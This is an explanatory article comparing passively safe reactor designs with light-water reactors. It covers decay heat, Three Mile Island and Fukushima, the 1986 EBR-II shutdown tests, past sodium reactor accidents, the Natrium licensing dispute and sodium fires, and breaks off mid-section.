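# Were passively safe reactor designs safer than light-water reactors?

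## Light-water reactors, their rivals and what "passively safe" means

A passively safe nuclear reactor relies on gravity, convection, expansion or conduction to protect its fuel in an accident, while a conventional plant relies largely on pumps, outside power and operators. In popular writing, the phrase usually refers to reactors that use liquid sodium, helium gas or molten salt instead of water. Light-water reactors (LWRs), which are cooled by ordinary water, supply around 90 per cent of the world's nuclear output, according to *Alternative reactor concepts*, an overview by Germany's Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE). According to a common account, the industry had safer designs available, chose water anyway, and then suffered accidents that those designs would have avoided.

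Part of that account is well founded. Atomic Insights' *Alvin Weinberg’s liquid fuel reactors* quotes Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped to invent the pressurised-water type of LWR, as saying that the type arose "not because it was cheap or inherently safer than other reactors" but because a compact, simple machine suited a submarine. This doesn't show that the losing designs were safer, since a design can win for reasons unrelated to safety and still be at least as safe as its rivals. BASE points out that some of the "novel" types have been under development for decades without producing a commercially competitive line, and that one of them, the sodium-cooled reactor at Kalkar in Germany, never started up because of safety concerns. Makhijani and Saleska (1996), in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, went further and called "inherently safe" reactors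 a nuclear myth, like electricity "too cheap to meter". Some of this disagreement is about how particular reactors performed, but much of it is about what people mean by "safe".

### What a reactor has to do

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, the fission products, and release heat along with two or three new neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction runs at a steady power. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than the fast ones that fission releases, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slows neutrons through collisions. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam.

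In his 1987 New Republic essay *Safe Nuclear Power*, Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced all the LWR's troubles to its choice of fuel, moderator and coolant. The LWR uses the same water as moderator and coolant. Its fuel is a uranium ceramic that withstands high temperatures but conducts heat poorly, so the inside of the fuel must get very hot for the heat to flow out. The ceramic is also brittle, and thin metal tubes called cladding hold it together. The cladding's melting point is well below the temperature of the fuel inside, so water has to flow past the tubes to keep them from melting.

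The water also has to be kept under pressure to stay dense at about 300°C. In a pressurised-water reactor (PWR), the pressure is up to about 160 bar and the water stays liquid. It boils a second body of water in a steam generator. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), the pressure is lower and steam forms in the reactor vessel itself.

In an accident, any reactor must perform three safety functions: stop the chain reaction, remove the heat, and confine the radioactive material. LWRs are good at stopping the reaction. Control rods that absorb neutrons drop or are driven into the core within seconds, and if the water boils away, the reaction tends to die out because the water is also the moderator. In an LWR, the cladding, the steel pressure vessel with its pipes, and a containment building confine the radioactive material. Removing the heat is the hardest of the three functions, and these barriers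 depend on it.

### Decay heat

Stopping the chain reaction doesn't stop the heat. The fission products are radioactive and keep giving off energy as they decay, whatever the control rods do. Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a teaching note on how well a simple formula predicts this decay heat, gives the formula as

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's operating thermal power, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had run before shutdown, with both times in seconds. The first term gives the decay heat of a reactor that had run forever. The second subtracts the heat from long-lived fission products that would not have built up in a shorter run.

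Take one hour after a year at full power. Then t is 3,600 and T about 31.5 million, the two terms come to 0.194 and 0.032, and 0.066 times their difference is 0.0107, or about 1 per cent. The same arithmetic for other times gives this:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor | 250 MW (thermal) module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW | 16 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 32 MW | 2.7 MW |
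| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 10 days | 0.22% | 6.6 MW | 0.55 MW |

These are estimates. Hokkaido University puts the formula's error within 20 per cent for times between one second and about twelve days. Training texts for plant staff differ by more than that. *Decay Heat* has the figure falling to about 2 per cent within the first hour, while *Reactor Operation Summary* gives less than 1 per cent after about an hour. The formula's origin is also uncertain. Many references credit a version of it to Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* did not find it in the papers usually cited, and notes that the versions in circulation differ only in their constant. These uncertainties don't change the engineering problem. Thirty-two megawatts of heat boils away about 14 kilograms of water every second, even though the reactor has shut down.

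Most of the case for small passive reactors rests on the figures in the last column of the table. A 250 MW module has a twelfth of the heat to lose, and it may also spread that heat far more thinly. *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984), a study of whether American nuclear power could recover, gives the power density of a PWR core as 100 kilowatts per litre, of a BWR core as 60, and of a small helium-cooled module as 3. One hour after shutdown, each litre of PWR core still produces roughly a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, while each litre of the module's core produces about 30 watts. Heat at that lower rate can leak out through the walls before the fuel gets hot enough to fail, whereas a PWR needs some means of carrying its heat away.

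### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Both of the best-known LWR accidents happened after the chain reaction had stopped.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2, a PWR in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically in about one second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed, but then stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that an instrument indicated the valve was closed and that the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. They judged the level from another tank, the pressuriser, which looked full, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. They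 also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The top of the core boiled dry, and the core overheated. About half of it melted, according to an earlier edition of the NRC's *Backgrounder*.

Yet little radioactivity got out. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received on average about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The accident destroyed the reactor's core but, by most accounts, had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A core can therefore melt without causing a public disaster, but this depends on the containment, which worked in Pennsylvania and did not work in Japan.

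On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the Japanese coast and sent a series of large tsunami waves ashore, as a fact-finding mission of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant the three BWRs then in operation shut down as designed. The earthquake had damaged the lines that brought electricity to the site, according to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), and the tsunami flooded the emergency generators. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the owner's own explanation, names the failure to cool as the cause and follows it through: the water level in the vessel fell, the core suffered damage, and confinement then failed too, releasing hydrogen and radioactive material. The hydrogen came mostly from hot cladding reacting with steam. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* calls it the worst accident at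 a nuclear plant since Chernobyl in 1986. (The Chernobyl reactor was not an LWR. It used graphite as its moderator, so losing water did not stop its chain reaction.)

High pressure made matters worse in both places. It drives coolant out through any opening, such as a valve stuck open. It also keeps replacement water out, since a fire engine's pump cannot push water into a vessel at tens of bar until someone lowers the pressure.

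Fukushima complicates the contrast between active water reactors and passive alternatives, because Unit 1 had a largely passive cooling system, the isolation condenser. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists it among the systems that can remove decay heat without alternating-current power. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back down. But the flow depends on valves. The tsunami knocked out the power that moved them and the lights that showed their position, and the condenser did little to save the core.

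### The three rival families

Sodium-cooled fast reactors (SFRs) have no moderator and use fast neutrons. Their liquid sodium coolant stays well below its boiling point, so the vessel does not need elevated pressure and a leak loses less coolant. The fuel is solid, usually uranium and plutonium in metal tubes. The claimed advantage comes from sodium's capacity to absorb heat. BASE accepts that a pool of sodium can absorb the decay heat even without circulation, so a power failure need not melt the core. Advocates add that some SFRs can shut themselves down as they warm up, a claim that American engineers tested in the 1980s.

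High-temperature gas-cooled reactors (HTGRs) use helium as coolant and graphite as moderator. Helium doesn't boil or burn, but it does need to be pressurised, though less than the water in a PWR. Weinberg and colleagues describe a large HTGR whose vessel could withstand 2,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice its working pressure, so the working pressure was about half a PWR's or lower. The fuel consists of TRISO particles, grains a millimetre or so across with sealed coats of carbon and silicon carbide, set in graphite blocks or balls. The large mass of graphite heats up slowly. If coolant stops flowing and nobody acts, Weinberg and colleagues estimate about ten hours before severe damage to the core, compared with tens of minutes in a PWR. In small modular HTGRs, the fuel should never get hot enough for such damage. Even BASE, which does not promote these reactors, says that the low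 power density rules out a core meltdown.

Molten-salt reactors (MSRs) dissolve the fuel in a liquid fluoride or chloride salt and circulate it at 600 to 700°C without elevated pressure. Because the fuel is already liquid, it cannot melt down in the ordinary sense. The usual safety concept is to drain the salt in an emergency into tanks whose shape and contents cannot sustain a chain reaction. Operators can also adjust the fuel and remove fission products while the reactor runs, which no solid-fuelled design allows. These claims rest on little operating experience. The United States last ran such reactors in two experiments in the 1950s and 1960s.

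### Passive safety and inherent safety

By the late 1980s, vendors were using "passive" and "inherent" largely as they chose. The IAEA convened specialists in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 and, after two further rounds of drafting, published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). One of the drafters' requirements was a "sanity test" that no definition should let Three Mile Island or Chernobyl count as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

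In this vocabulary, inherent safety means that the designer has eliminated a particular hazard through the choice of materials and concept. A plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else fails. To make a whole plant inherently safe, the designer would have to eliminate every hazard, including the fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity (the capacity for a runaway chain reaction), and the energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. The IAEA thought this apparently impossible at practical sizes and advised against calling any whole plant "inherently safe". Among the rival designs, using sodium at low pressure eliminates the hazard of a pressurised coolant but introduces the risk of violent chemical reactions, and no choice of coolant eliminates the hazard of decay heat.

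Passive safety is a weaker property. The hazard remains, and a device deals with it without external power, signals or forces. To move from its normal state to its safe state a system needs something to trigger the change, something to drive it, and a means of carrying on afterwards. If it supplies all of these itself, it is passive. The IAEA distinguished four categories:

| Category | Moving fluid | Moving parts | Outside signal | Example |
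|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Fuel cladding; heat that leaves the core by conduction and radiation alone |
| B | Yes | No | No | Air or water that circulates by convection |
| C | Optional | Yes | No | Tanks that empty through check valves when pressure falls |
| D | Optional | Yes | Yes, to start only | Control rods that fall under gravity after a trip signal |

In category D, the energy to start the system must come from a store such as a battery, and an operator can't start it manually. LWRs already contain examples from every category but also rely on active systems, and some newer LWRs rely much more on passive cooling. The term "passive" therefore doesn't distinguish LWRs from their rivals.

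Passive does not mean reliable either. The drafters argued over check valves, flaps that let fluid through in only one direction. Some did not want to call these valves passive because they doubted that they worked often enough. The group decided to define passivity by the principle of operation and to establish reliability separately, case by case. Passive devices can still jam, crack or corrode, and people can disable them. Active systems have the advantage that operators can adjust them, which may be what a confused accident requires.

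### The claims of the 1980s

The strong claims came before these definitions, in the slump after Three Mile Island. American utilities had ordered no new reactor since 1978, and by 1983 they had cancelled 58. Weinberg and colleagues, at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, asked whether a more forgiving reactor could revive the industry. They found two promising candidates: the modular HTGR and PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimately Safe), a Swedish concept that was itself a pressurised-water reactor.

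The design sank the core and the rest of the primary circuit in a huge pool of cold water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Openings at the top and bottom connected the pool with the hot circuit. In normal operation, the pumps kept the two bodies of water in balance, so they hardly mixed. If the pumps stopped, cold water flowed up through the core by convection, stopped the reaction and carried away the heat. The pool held enough water to cool the core for a week. No valve had to open and no instrument had to detect a fault. But nobody had built such a reactor, and the paper acknowledged that the behaviour of the boundary between hot and cold water was "surprisingly complex" and that the computer model of it was uncertain.

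This study was more moderate than popular retellings tend to suggest. It judged every commercial type, LWRs included, "sufficiently safe" by the median calculated chance of a core melt, and estimated that changes since Three Mile Island had cut that chance for LWRs by a factor of three to six. Its criticism was that this safety depended on active equipment and on operators responding properly, and that each improvement added cost and complexity. It called for a prototype of about 100 MW (electric), at around $500 million, to test whether PIUS or a similar design would work.

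Lidsky was far less cautious. In his New Republic essay, he called the LWR "an exceedingly complex, unforgiving device" and asserted that engineers could already build reactors able to lose any combination of components "without even the possibility, of fuel damage". He meant small gas-cooled reactors with high-temperature fuel, at most about a tenth the size of existing plants. He pointed to a prototype that had run since 1967, the AVR pebble-bed reactor at Jülich in Germany, whose later record is much less favorable. He also expected the small reactors to produce electricity at less than half the cost of the LWRs then under construction.

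Lidsky's better argument was that a passively safe reactor's safety could be tested. An LWR's safety rests on layers of backup, and nobody can test the whole arrangement, because the test would mean disabling the backups and perhaps melting a core. Engineers calculate the odds of an accident instead, and after hundreds of millions of dollars of such work they still disagreed. If a reactor can survive the loss of all cooling, its builders could demonstrate this in public, and regulators could license it by test, as they do an aircraft that has to fly with an engine off. This is a real advantage, but a narrower one than Lidsky claimed, because a test shows only what happens in the accident that the testers stage. Weinberg and colleagues, who also called the modular HTGR inherently safe, conceded a few pages later that an earthquake, explosion or attack might break the system open and expose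 irradiated fuel "to combustion in air". Under the IAEA's later definition, that possibility is enough to rule out calling the reactor inherently safe.

### Safer in what sense?

Much of the argument since then has run three different questions together.

The easiest question to settle is whether one design is safer than another in a specific accident, such as a total loss of pumps and power. The test is to compare what happens to the fuel in each design. By this test, there is a very good case that a small HTGR is safer than the LWRs of the 1970s, for the reasons in the decay-heat arithmetic above.

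Whether a passively safe reactor is safer overall than an LWR depends on every accident it can have, weighted by how often each happens and how much harm it does. These include accidents an LWR cannot have, such as sodium fires. The comparison also needs a common measure of harm, because fuel damage, radiation doses, injuries to workers and a contaminated building are different things. Weinberg and colleagues reported that the calculated chance of fuel damage in the large HTGR of their day was comparable to a PWR's, though the damage would have been milder. The two would therefore rank about equal by frequency of fuel damage, but the HTGR would rank as safer by the amount of radioactive material released.

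The safety of a design's whole fuel cycle also depends on what happens outside the reactor: enriching uranium, making and moving fuel, reprocessing it, storing the waste, and keeping weapons material out of the wrong hands. A sodium-cooled reactor might withstand a power failure better than any LWR and, depending on how its owner configures it, breed weapons-grade plutonium. Pistner, Englert and colleagues (2024) therefore use separate criteria for safety, for fuel supply and waste, and for proliferation when they assess each family of reactors in *Analysis and Evaluation of the Development Status, Safety and Regulatory Framework*, an expert report for BASE.

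## Sodium-cooled reactors that shut themselves down, and the accidents this leaves open

In an emergency, a light-water reactor relies on its control rods to stop the chain reaction. Some sodium-cooled fast reactors can shut down without them, because the core expands as it heats and the expansion stops the reaction. In April 1986, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory showed this at full power on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho. It is probably the most convincing experiment in support of an alternative to the light-water reactor. But EBR-II was small, used metal fuel and had pumps that slowed gradually. If a much bigger sodium-cooled fast reactor lost its flow quickly and its sodium boiled, the power could rise instead of falling.

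### How the core loses power as it heats

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. At zero reactivity the power stays constant, above zero it grows, and below zero it falls. Physicists measure reactivity in units called dollars. Between zero and one dollar, growth depends on a small share of neutrons that fission products release seconds or minutes late, and this delay keeps the growth slow enough to control. Above one dollar, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times in a fraction of a second.

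A fast core is compact, and many of its neutrons escape through the sides before they split an atom. If the pumps stop and the control rods fail to drop, the sodium moves more slowly past the fuel and gets hotter. The heat lengthens the fuel pins and expands the steel structures that hold the fuel assemblies, which spreads the assemblies apart. The same uranium then fills a slightly larger volume, so more neutrons escape. Hotter uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons over a wider range of energies (the Doppler effect). Together, these effects push reactivity below zero, and the power falls.

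But falling power also cools the fuel, which shrinks again and absorbs fewer neutrons. This adds back some reactivity, so the power stays down only if the effect of the hotter sodium and steel outweighs that of the cooler fuel. Metal fuel has a large advantage here because it conducts heat so well that even at full power it is not much hotter than the sodium around it, so it cools only a little when the power falls. Oxide fuel, a ceramic like the fuel in an LWR, runs far hotter inside. As it cools it adds back much more reactivity, and the sodium has to get hotter to compensate.

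Let P and F be the power and the coolant flow as fractions of their normal values, and let ΔT be the rise in temperature of the sodium entering the core. The power settles where

A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) + C·ΔT = 0

A covers the effects that depend only on power, which arise mainly because the fuel is hotter than the sodium. B covers the effects that depend on how much the sodium heats up as it passes through the core, which is proportional to power divided by flow. C covers the effects of the incoming sodium's temperature. All three should be negative.

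The figures for EBR-II come from Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*. A and B together were about −0.30 dollars, with at least 85 per cent of that in B. C was −0.004 dollars per degree Fahrenheit, or −0.0072 per degree Celsius. (The paper prints 0.0022 for the Celsius figure, apparently because someone divided by 1.8 instead of multiplying.)

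If the reactor can no longer pass its heat to the steam plant but the pumps keep running, F stays at 1 and the power falls to nearly zero when ΔT reaches 0.30/0.0072, or about 42°C. If the pumps fail instead, and the incoming sodium stays at its usual temperature, P/F settles at 1 + A/B, which is at most about 1.18, so the sodium's temperature rise through the core is at most about 18 per cent larger than usual. In a core where A and B were equal, which is nearer to what oxide fuel would give, P/F would settle at 2 and the temperature rise would be twice the usual.

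The equation gives only the temperatures at which the reactor settles. Before then, the sodium can get much hotter, because the pumps may slow down faster than the power falls.

The fuel keeps producing decay heat after the chain reaction stops. Sodium can carry this heat away without a pump, because hot sodium is lighter than cool sodium and so rises out of the core, gives up its heat and sinks back. In a pool-type reactor such as EBR-II, where the core and its pumps sit in one large tank, the heat goes first into the surrounding sodium and then to coolers that release it into the air.

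### The tests of April 1986

EBR-II produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Argonne worked up to the final tests over two years, with 19 runs in which the pumps stopped and the control rods stayed out. The first six, in May 1985, started from a sixth of full power. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* explains the caution: the engineers wanted to stay well below the temperature at which uranium fuel and steel cladding form a eutectic, a mixture that melts at a lower temperature than either metal does alone. ("Scram" is the industry's word for an emergency shutdown.)

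On 3 April 1986, with the reactor at or near full power, the operators cut the electricity to its main pumps to simulate a blackout. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. Temperatures in the core rose sharply, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell as the chain reaction died away. A small battery-powered auxiliary pump helped the natural circulation. Neither the operators nor the automatic system inserted the rods. Planchon and colleagues found no damage to the core or the plant.

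The team had predicted that the cladding on the hottest pin could reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainty, well above the usual limit of 715°C for the more frequent kinds of fault. To justify a higher limit, they heated samples of fuel in furnaces and ran a test assembly hot in the reactor until its cladding broke, which released only fission gas. Nobody measured the peak cladding temperature directly, but thermometers in an instrumented assembly measured the sodium, and those readings agreed well with the calculations.

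The second test also began at full power. The operators stopped the flow in the secondary sodium loop, which carried heat from the pool to the steam generators, and blocked the automatic opening of the emergency coolers. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, as the equation predicts, and the reactor shut itself down. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. This test was much gentler than the first and needed no changes to the plant's hardware.

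In its popular account, Idaho National Laboratory says the operators took EBR-II's shutdown systems out of service. The engineers' own description is that they bypassed the normal trips for loss of flow but armed a special trip that would have dropped the rods if the instrumented assembly got too hot. The special trip didn't have to act, so the result stands. They included it because they had calculated that the reactor would need its rods if the pumps stopped too quickly from high power. They also disconnected the motors that move the control rods, because a rod withdrawing by mistake during the test could "easily overpower" the feedback.

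The laboratory also compares the test with the failures that melted the cores at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island, however, the control rods had worked, and the core melted because it lost its water. Neither EBR-II test involved a loss of coolant, although a pool of sodium at low pressure makes such a loss much less likely.

### What the tests left out

How slowly the pumps stopped made a large difference. In an earlier full-power run, number 39 in the series, the engineers made the pumps take 300 seconds to stop. The predicted peak for the hottest cladding was 672°C, which was 130°C lower than for the blackout test, even though the auxiliary pump was off. Planchon and colleagues concluded that a designer can choose a pump that stops slowly enough to keep the core cool. They were right, but the shutdown then depends on a machine as well as on physics. EBR-II's pumps took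 95 seconds to stop only because the engineers had rebuilt the controls so that heavy motor-generators stayed connected and kept driving the pumps as the generators ran down. None of the full-power tests included a seized pump.

The tests also provide little direct evidence about oxide fuel or much larger cores. Planchon and colleagues expected oxide fuel to respond much less favourably, for the reasons above. They argued from calculations that commercial-sized metal-fuelled reactors would share EBR-II's useful feedback. They may well be right about the feedback from expansion. But a bigger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the sides, and this has serious consequences if the sodium boils, which it never did in these tests.

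Another omission was a blockage. Stopping the pumps reduces the flow to every assembly, so the whole core heats up and expands, which lowers its power. If debris blocks one or two assemblies, their fuel can melt while the rest of the core stays at its normal temperature. Most of the core then does not expand, so the overall power hardly changes.

### Three cores that melted

Sodium-cooled and related reactors had already suffered accidents of this kind, as well as one in which heating the core increased its power.

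The core of EBR-I, the predecessor of EBR-II, partly melted on 29 November 1955. EBR-I was a fast reactor cooled by an alloy of sodium and potassium, and its engineers were investigating why its power tended to rise as it warmed. They stopped the coolant flow and let the power climb. An operator then used the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of the fast shutdown. By the time the mistake was corrected a few seconds later, between 40 and 50 per cent of the core had melted. The power tended to rise because the side of each fuel rod facing the centre of the core was hotter and expanded more, so the rods bowed inwards and brought the fuel closer together. A later core with firmly braced fuel rods did not have the problem.

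Whether thermal expansion makes a fast reactor safer depends on which way the metal moves, and designers have to make sure it moves the right way in each core. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, asked the designers of a new SFR to quantify their margin against a net positive reactivity coefficient. The committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) explains that predicting the feedback requires complex calculations of how the fuel rods deform within the structure that restrains them.

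The Sodium Reactor Experiment, near Los Angeles, used graphite to slow its neutrons, so it was not a fast reactor. In July 1959 an oily liquid used to cool a pump's seals leaked into the sodium, decomposed in the heat and left deposits that blocked coolant channels. The blockages damaged 13 of the 43 fuel elements, some by melting. The operators had kept running the reactor, with interruptions, for about two weeks despite abnormal temperatures and a power surge. People still dispute how much radioactivity escaped.

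Fermi 1, a commercial-scale fast reactor in Michigan, partly melted on 5 October 1966. A piece of zirconium sheet had come loose at the bottom of the vessel, and the flowing sodium carried it up against the inlets of the fuel assemblies. The operators noticed odd readings and then radiation alarms, but fuel in two assemblies had melted by the time they shut the reactor down. The sheet was part of a lining that the builders had added late in the project to limit the effects of a meltdown. In *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, a critical survey for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Edwin Lyman (2021) cites Fermi 1 as an SFR abandoned after a serious accident, though its owners first repaired it and ran it again for a time.

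Later designers learned from these early reactors. EBR-I's bowing has a known remedy, and later fuel assemblies have several inlets so that one piece of debris can't block them all. The blockages at the other two reactors are still useful for judging the 1986 tests, because in both cases the damage was local, the reactor did not shut itself down, and people had to notice that something was wrong.

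### What happens if the sodium boils

In an LWR, boiling tends to stop the chain reaction because water is the moderator. Sodium also slows neutrons a little, though that is not its purpose. If it boils away, the neutrons stay faster, and faster neutrons release more new neutrons when they cause fission. The core also stops losing the few neutrons that the sodium absorbed. Both effects raise reactivity, but neutrons escape more easily from a core with empty channels, which lowers reactivity.

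The void coefficient is the net result, and it depends on the size of the core and where the sodium is lost. In a core as small as EBR-II's, the extra leakage outweighs the other effects, so losing sodium reduces the power. In the middle of a large core, neutrons must travel far to escape, so losing sodium there raises the power. Plutonium fuel makes this increase larger.

Sodium boils at about 880°C at atmospheric pressure. *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems*, by IRSN, France's technical institute for nuclear safety, puts this about 300°C above normal operating temperature and says the margin gives operators several hours if cooling is lost. But IRSN adds that nobody can guarantee the strength of the reactor's structures near the boiling point. That estimate of several hours also applies only if the chain reaction has stopped. In an unprotected loss of flow, where the pumps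 and the control rods fail together, operators may have less than a minute.

In rough outline, the accident begins when the pumps lose power and the sodium in the core heats up. The fuel expands at once, but the heavy steel structures take longer to warm, so only part of the feedback arrives in time. If the pumps coast down gradually, the power can fall along with the flow and the reactor survives, as EBR-II did. If they seize, the flow collapses within seconds while the power is still high. Sodium boils in the hottest assemblies, usually near the top, and the vapour pushes liquid out of the channels. As the empty region spreads down towards the middle of the core, rising reactivity increases the power, which boils more sodium. Soon the fuel has no liquid around it and begins to melt.

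What happens next depends on where the molten fuel goes. An LWR core needs water between its fuel rods, so a heap of its melted fuel is usually less reactive than the original core. A fast core needs no moderator, and squeezing its fuel together makes it more reactive. If the molten fuel spreads out or is swept away from the centre, the reaction stops. If it collects, a much larger burst of power may follow, perhaps strong enough to push sodium out of the vessel. Engineers call this a hypothetical core disruptive accident, and designers of earlier SFRs took it into account. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mentions a 2022 study that assumed such an accident would force 350 kilograms of sodium into the containment.

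Metal fuel probably helps here too. It stores less heat than oxide fuel, and the national-laboratory studies the committee relies on found that melted metal fuel is unlikely to add reactivity, especially compared with oxide. Nobody has tested this on a full-sized core.

### The dispute over Natrium

TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, is building Natrium, an 840 MW (thermal) SFR, at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor uses metal fuel and has more than thirteen times EBR-II's thermal power. Lyman argued in comments to the NRC that TerraPower's construction permit application left out the most severe accidents known to be credible for fast reactors. His main example, as quoted in Energy Central's *UCS debunks the Gates sodium-cooled fast reactor*, is an unprotected loss of flow. He says Natrium depends on "artificial" mechanisms to keep its pumps turning, and that if these fail, the sodium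 could boil, the fuel could melt and the power could rise tenfold. He compares the resulting destruction to Chernobyl and expects a significant fraction of the core's radioactive material to escape, because the plant would have no containment able to withstand the pressure.

Lyman also thinks that TerraPower understated how much radioactive material would escape. In its application, the company estimated a release well below that of a severe accident with containment failure at Surry, an LWR plant in Virginia. Lyman contrasted this with a proposed fast test reactor, for which the US Department of Energy assumed that much larger fractions of the core's contents would escape.

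TerraPower did analyse an unprotected loss of flow, and the results appear in an appendix to the advisory committee's letter. In the company's preliminary calculations, some fuel rods fail when the pumps lose power and coast down, but there is no boiling or melting. It found the same for the accidental withdrawal of one control rod. But TerraPower accepts that fuel could melt or sodium could boil if several rods withdrew or both pumps seized. Its proposed defences are an interlock to stop more than one rod from withdrawing, and pumps that let enough sodium flow past a locked rotor for natural circulation to start. The interlock had no safety classification when the committee reviewed the design, and TerraPower planned to reconsider that.

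Both sides think that a sudden loss of flow could boil the sodium if the control rods were not inserted, so they agree about more than Lyman's language suggests. They disagree about whether such an accident is likely enough to matter and how violent it would be.

TerraPower argues that a core disruptive accident is unlikely because Natrium can insert its rods by gravity or by motor, and either of two independent systems can signal the insertion. Both insertion methods and both signalling systems would have to fail, along with the pumps, for such an accident to happen. The company intends to show in its application for an operating licence that the accident is not credible, and it will not design the plant around the consequences.

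This step is decisive because the licensing method groups accidents by calculated frequency and allows larger doses for rarer ones. It sets no dose limit for accidents below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in two million years of operation, though the applicant must still look for sudden jumps in the consequences. TerraPower told the committee that it would examine any sequence with a frequency above 10⁻⁷ a year at 95 per cent confidence, and any sequence, however rare, that would give more than 1,000 rem at the site boundary over 30 days. It had not found one with a dose that high, even among the unprotected accidents.

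The NRC staff's draft safety evaluation shows a weakness in that reassurance. For the rarest events, including some in which sodium boils locally, TerraPower calculated the release on the assumption that bulk boiling does not occur, and acknowledged that this might understate the total risk. The staff accepted the assumption because the method didn't require TerraPower to count events that rare and the results were far below the limits. That is reasonable as procedure, but it doesn't answer Lyman's worry about bulk boiling, because a calculation that excludes bulk boiling can't show that it is harmless, however large the margin.

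The same problem affects the claim that low-pressure sodium provides no force to drive radioactive material out of the plant. This is true as long as liquid sodium covers the core, and it is an advantage over an LWR, but a core disruptive accident would itself generate such a force.

The frequency estimates were also incomplete because, at this stage, they covered only faults that begin inside the plant. They left out earthquakes, which could disrupt the pumps, rods and core geometry at the same time. TerraPower plans to mount the reactor on seismic isolators, and the advisory committee asked for particular attention to how shaking affects the core's reactivity. It also asked for closer study of the case of two locked pumps, and for proof that natural circulation will work and that the cooling systems' long air passages will stay open.

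None of this led the committee or the staff to oppose the permit. In a draft chapter summarising its findings, the NRC staff judged that the accidents TerraPower had analysed were unlikely to cause off-site doses above the guidelines. The NRC (2025) announced in December that the final evaluation had found no safety reason to refuse the permit. But according to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the staff made no finding on the safety of any particular design feature, because TerraPower had not asked for one. Nobody petitioned to intervene, so there was no contested hearing on Lyman's objections.

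Lyman's most practical objection is that a builder can't simply add a strong, pressure-resisting containment to a nearly finished plant. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that TerraPower expects to complete construction by the end of February 2031 and to seek its operating licence after that. If the NRC then decides that a core disruptive accident is credible after all, the building that would have to contain it will already have been built.

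## Sodium leaks, fires and reactions with water

Sodium leaks are common, unlike the core disruptive accident at the centre of the Natrium dispute, which is hypothetical. *Caloporteur sodium* (Sauvage 2012), a review of operating experience for the French utility EDF, put the average at about one leak a year for each sodium-cooled fast reactor in operation. Most leaks were small, but some caused fires, and in 1987 steam leaking into the sodium of a British reactor burst 40 steam tubes. There is no record of a sodium fire at a power reactor harming the public. But sodium accidents kept several reactors shut for months or years, and one accident did much to end Japan's breeder programme.

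### Why designers choose sodium

Sodium coolant operates at low pressure and well below its boiling point. It also conducts heat very well and hardly corrodes steel if operators keep it pure. In the IAEA's *Unusual occurrences during LMFR operation* (2000), operators from several countries describe what went wrong at their liquid-metal fast reactors. The summary concludes that with such a mild coolant there should be "nothing to provoke loss of the sodium system integrity".

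That summary lists only one inherent disadvantage of sodium, its reactions with air and water. Sauvage adds that sodium is opaque, so inspectors rely on ultrasound and temperature readings, and crews move fuel without being able to see it. Sodium is also solid below 98°C, so operators keep it at about 180°C even when the reactor is off, and they need electric heaters to warm the pipes before sodium enters them. Anything taken out of the sodium needs careful washing, which gives off hydrogen.

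### What happens in air and in water

Hot sodium burns in air:

4Na + O₂ → 2Na₂O

Burning a kilogram of sodium releases about 9 megajoules, roughly a fifth as much as petrol. The flames are short, but the fire gives off a dense white smoke of sodium oxide, which turns into caustic soda as it picks up moisture. A spray of sodium burns much faster than a pool, which burns only at its surface. *Metal Fire Implications for Advanced Reactors, Part 1* (Olivier, Radel and colleagues, 2007), a literature review from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a spray fire at a solar plant near Almería in Spain, which used sodium to store heat. In 1986 a seal gave way while workers were repairing a valve, and gas at about 5 bar drove out a jet of sodium. The fire injured several people and heated nearby materials to as much as 1,450°C.

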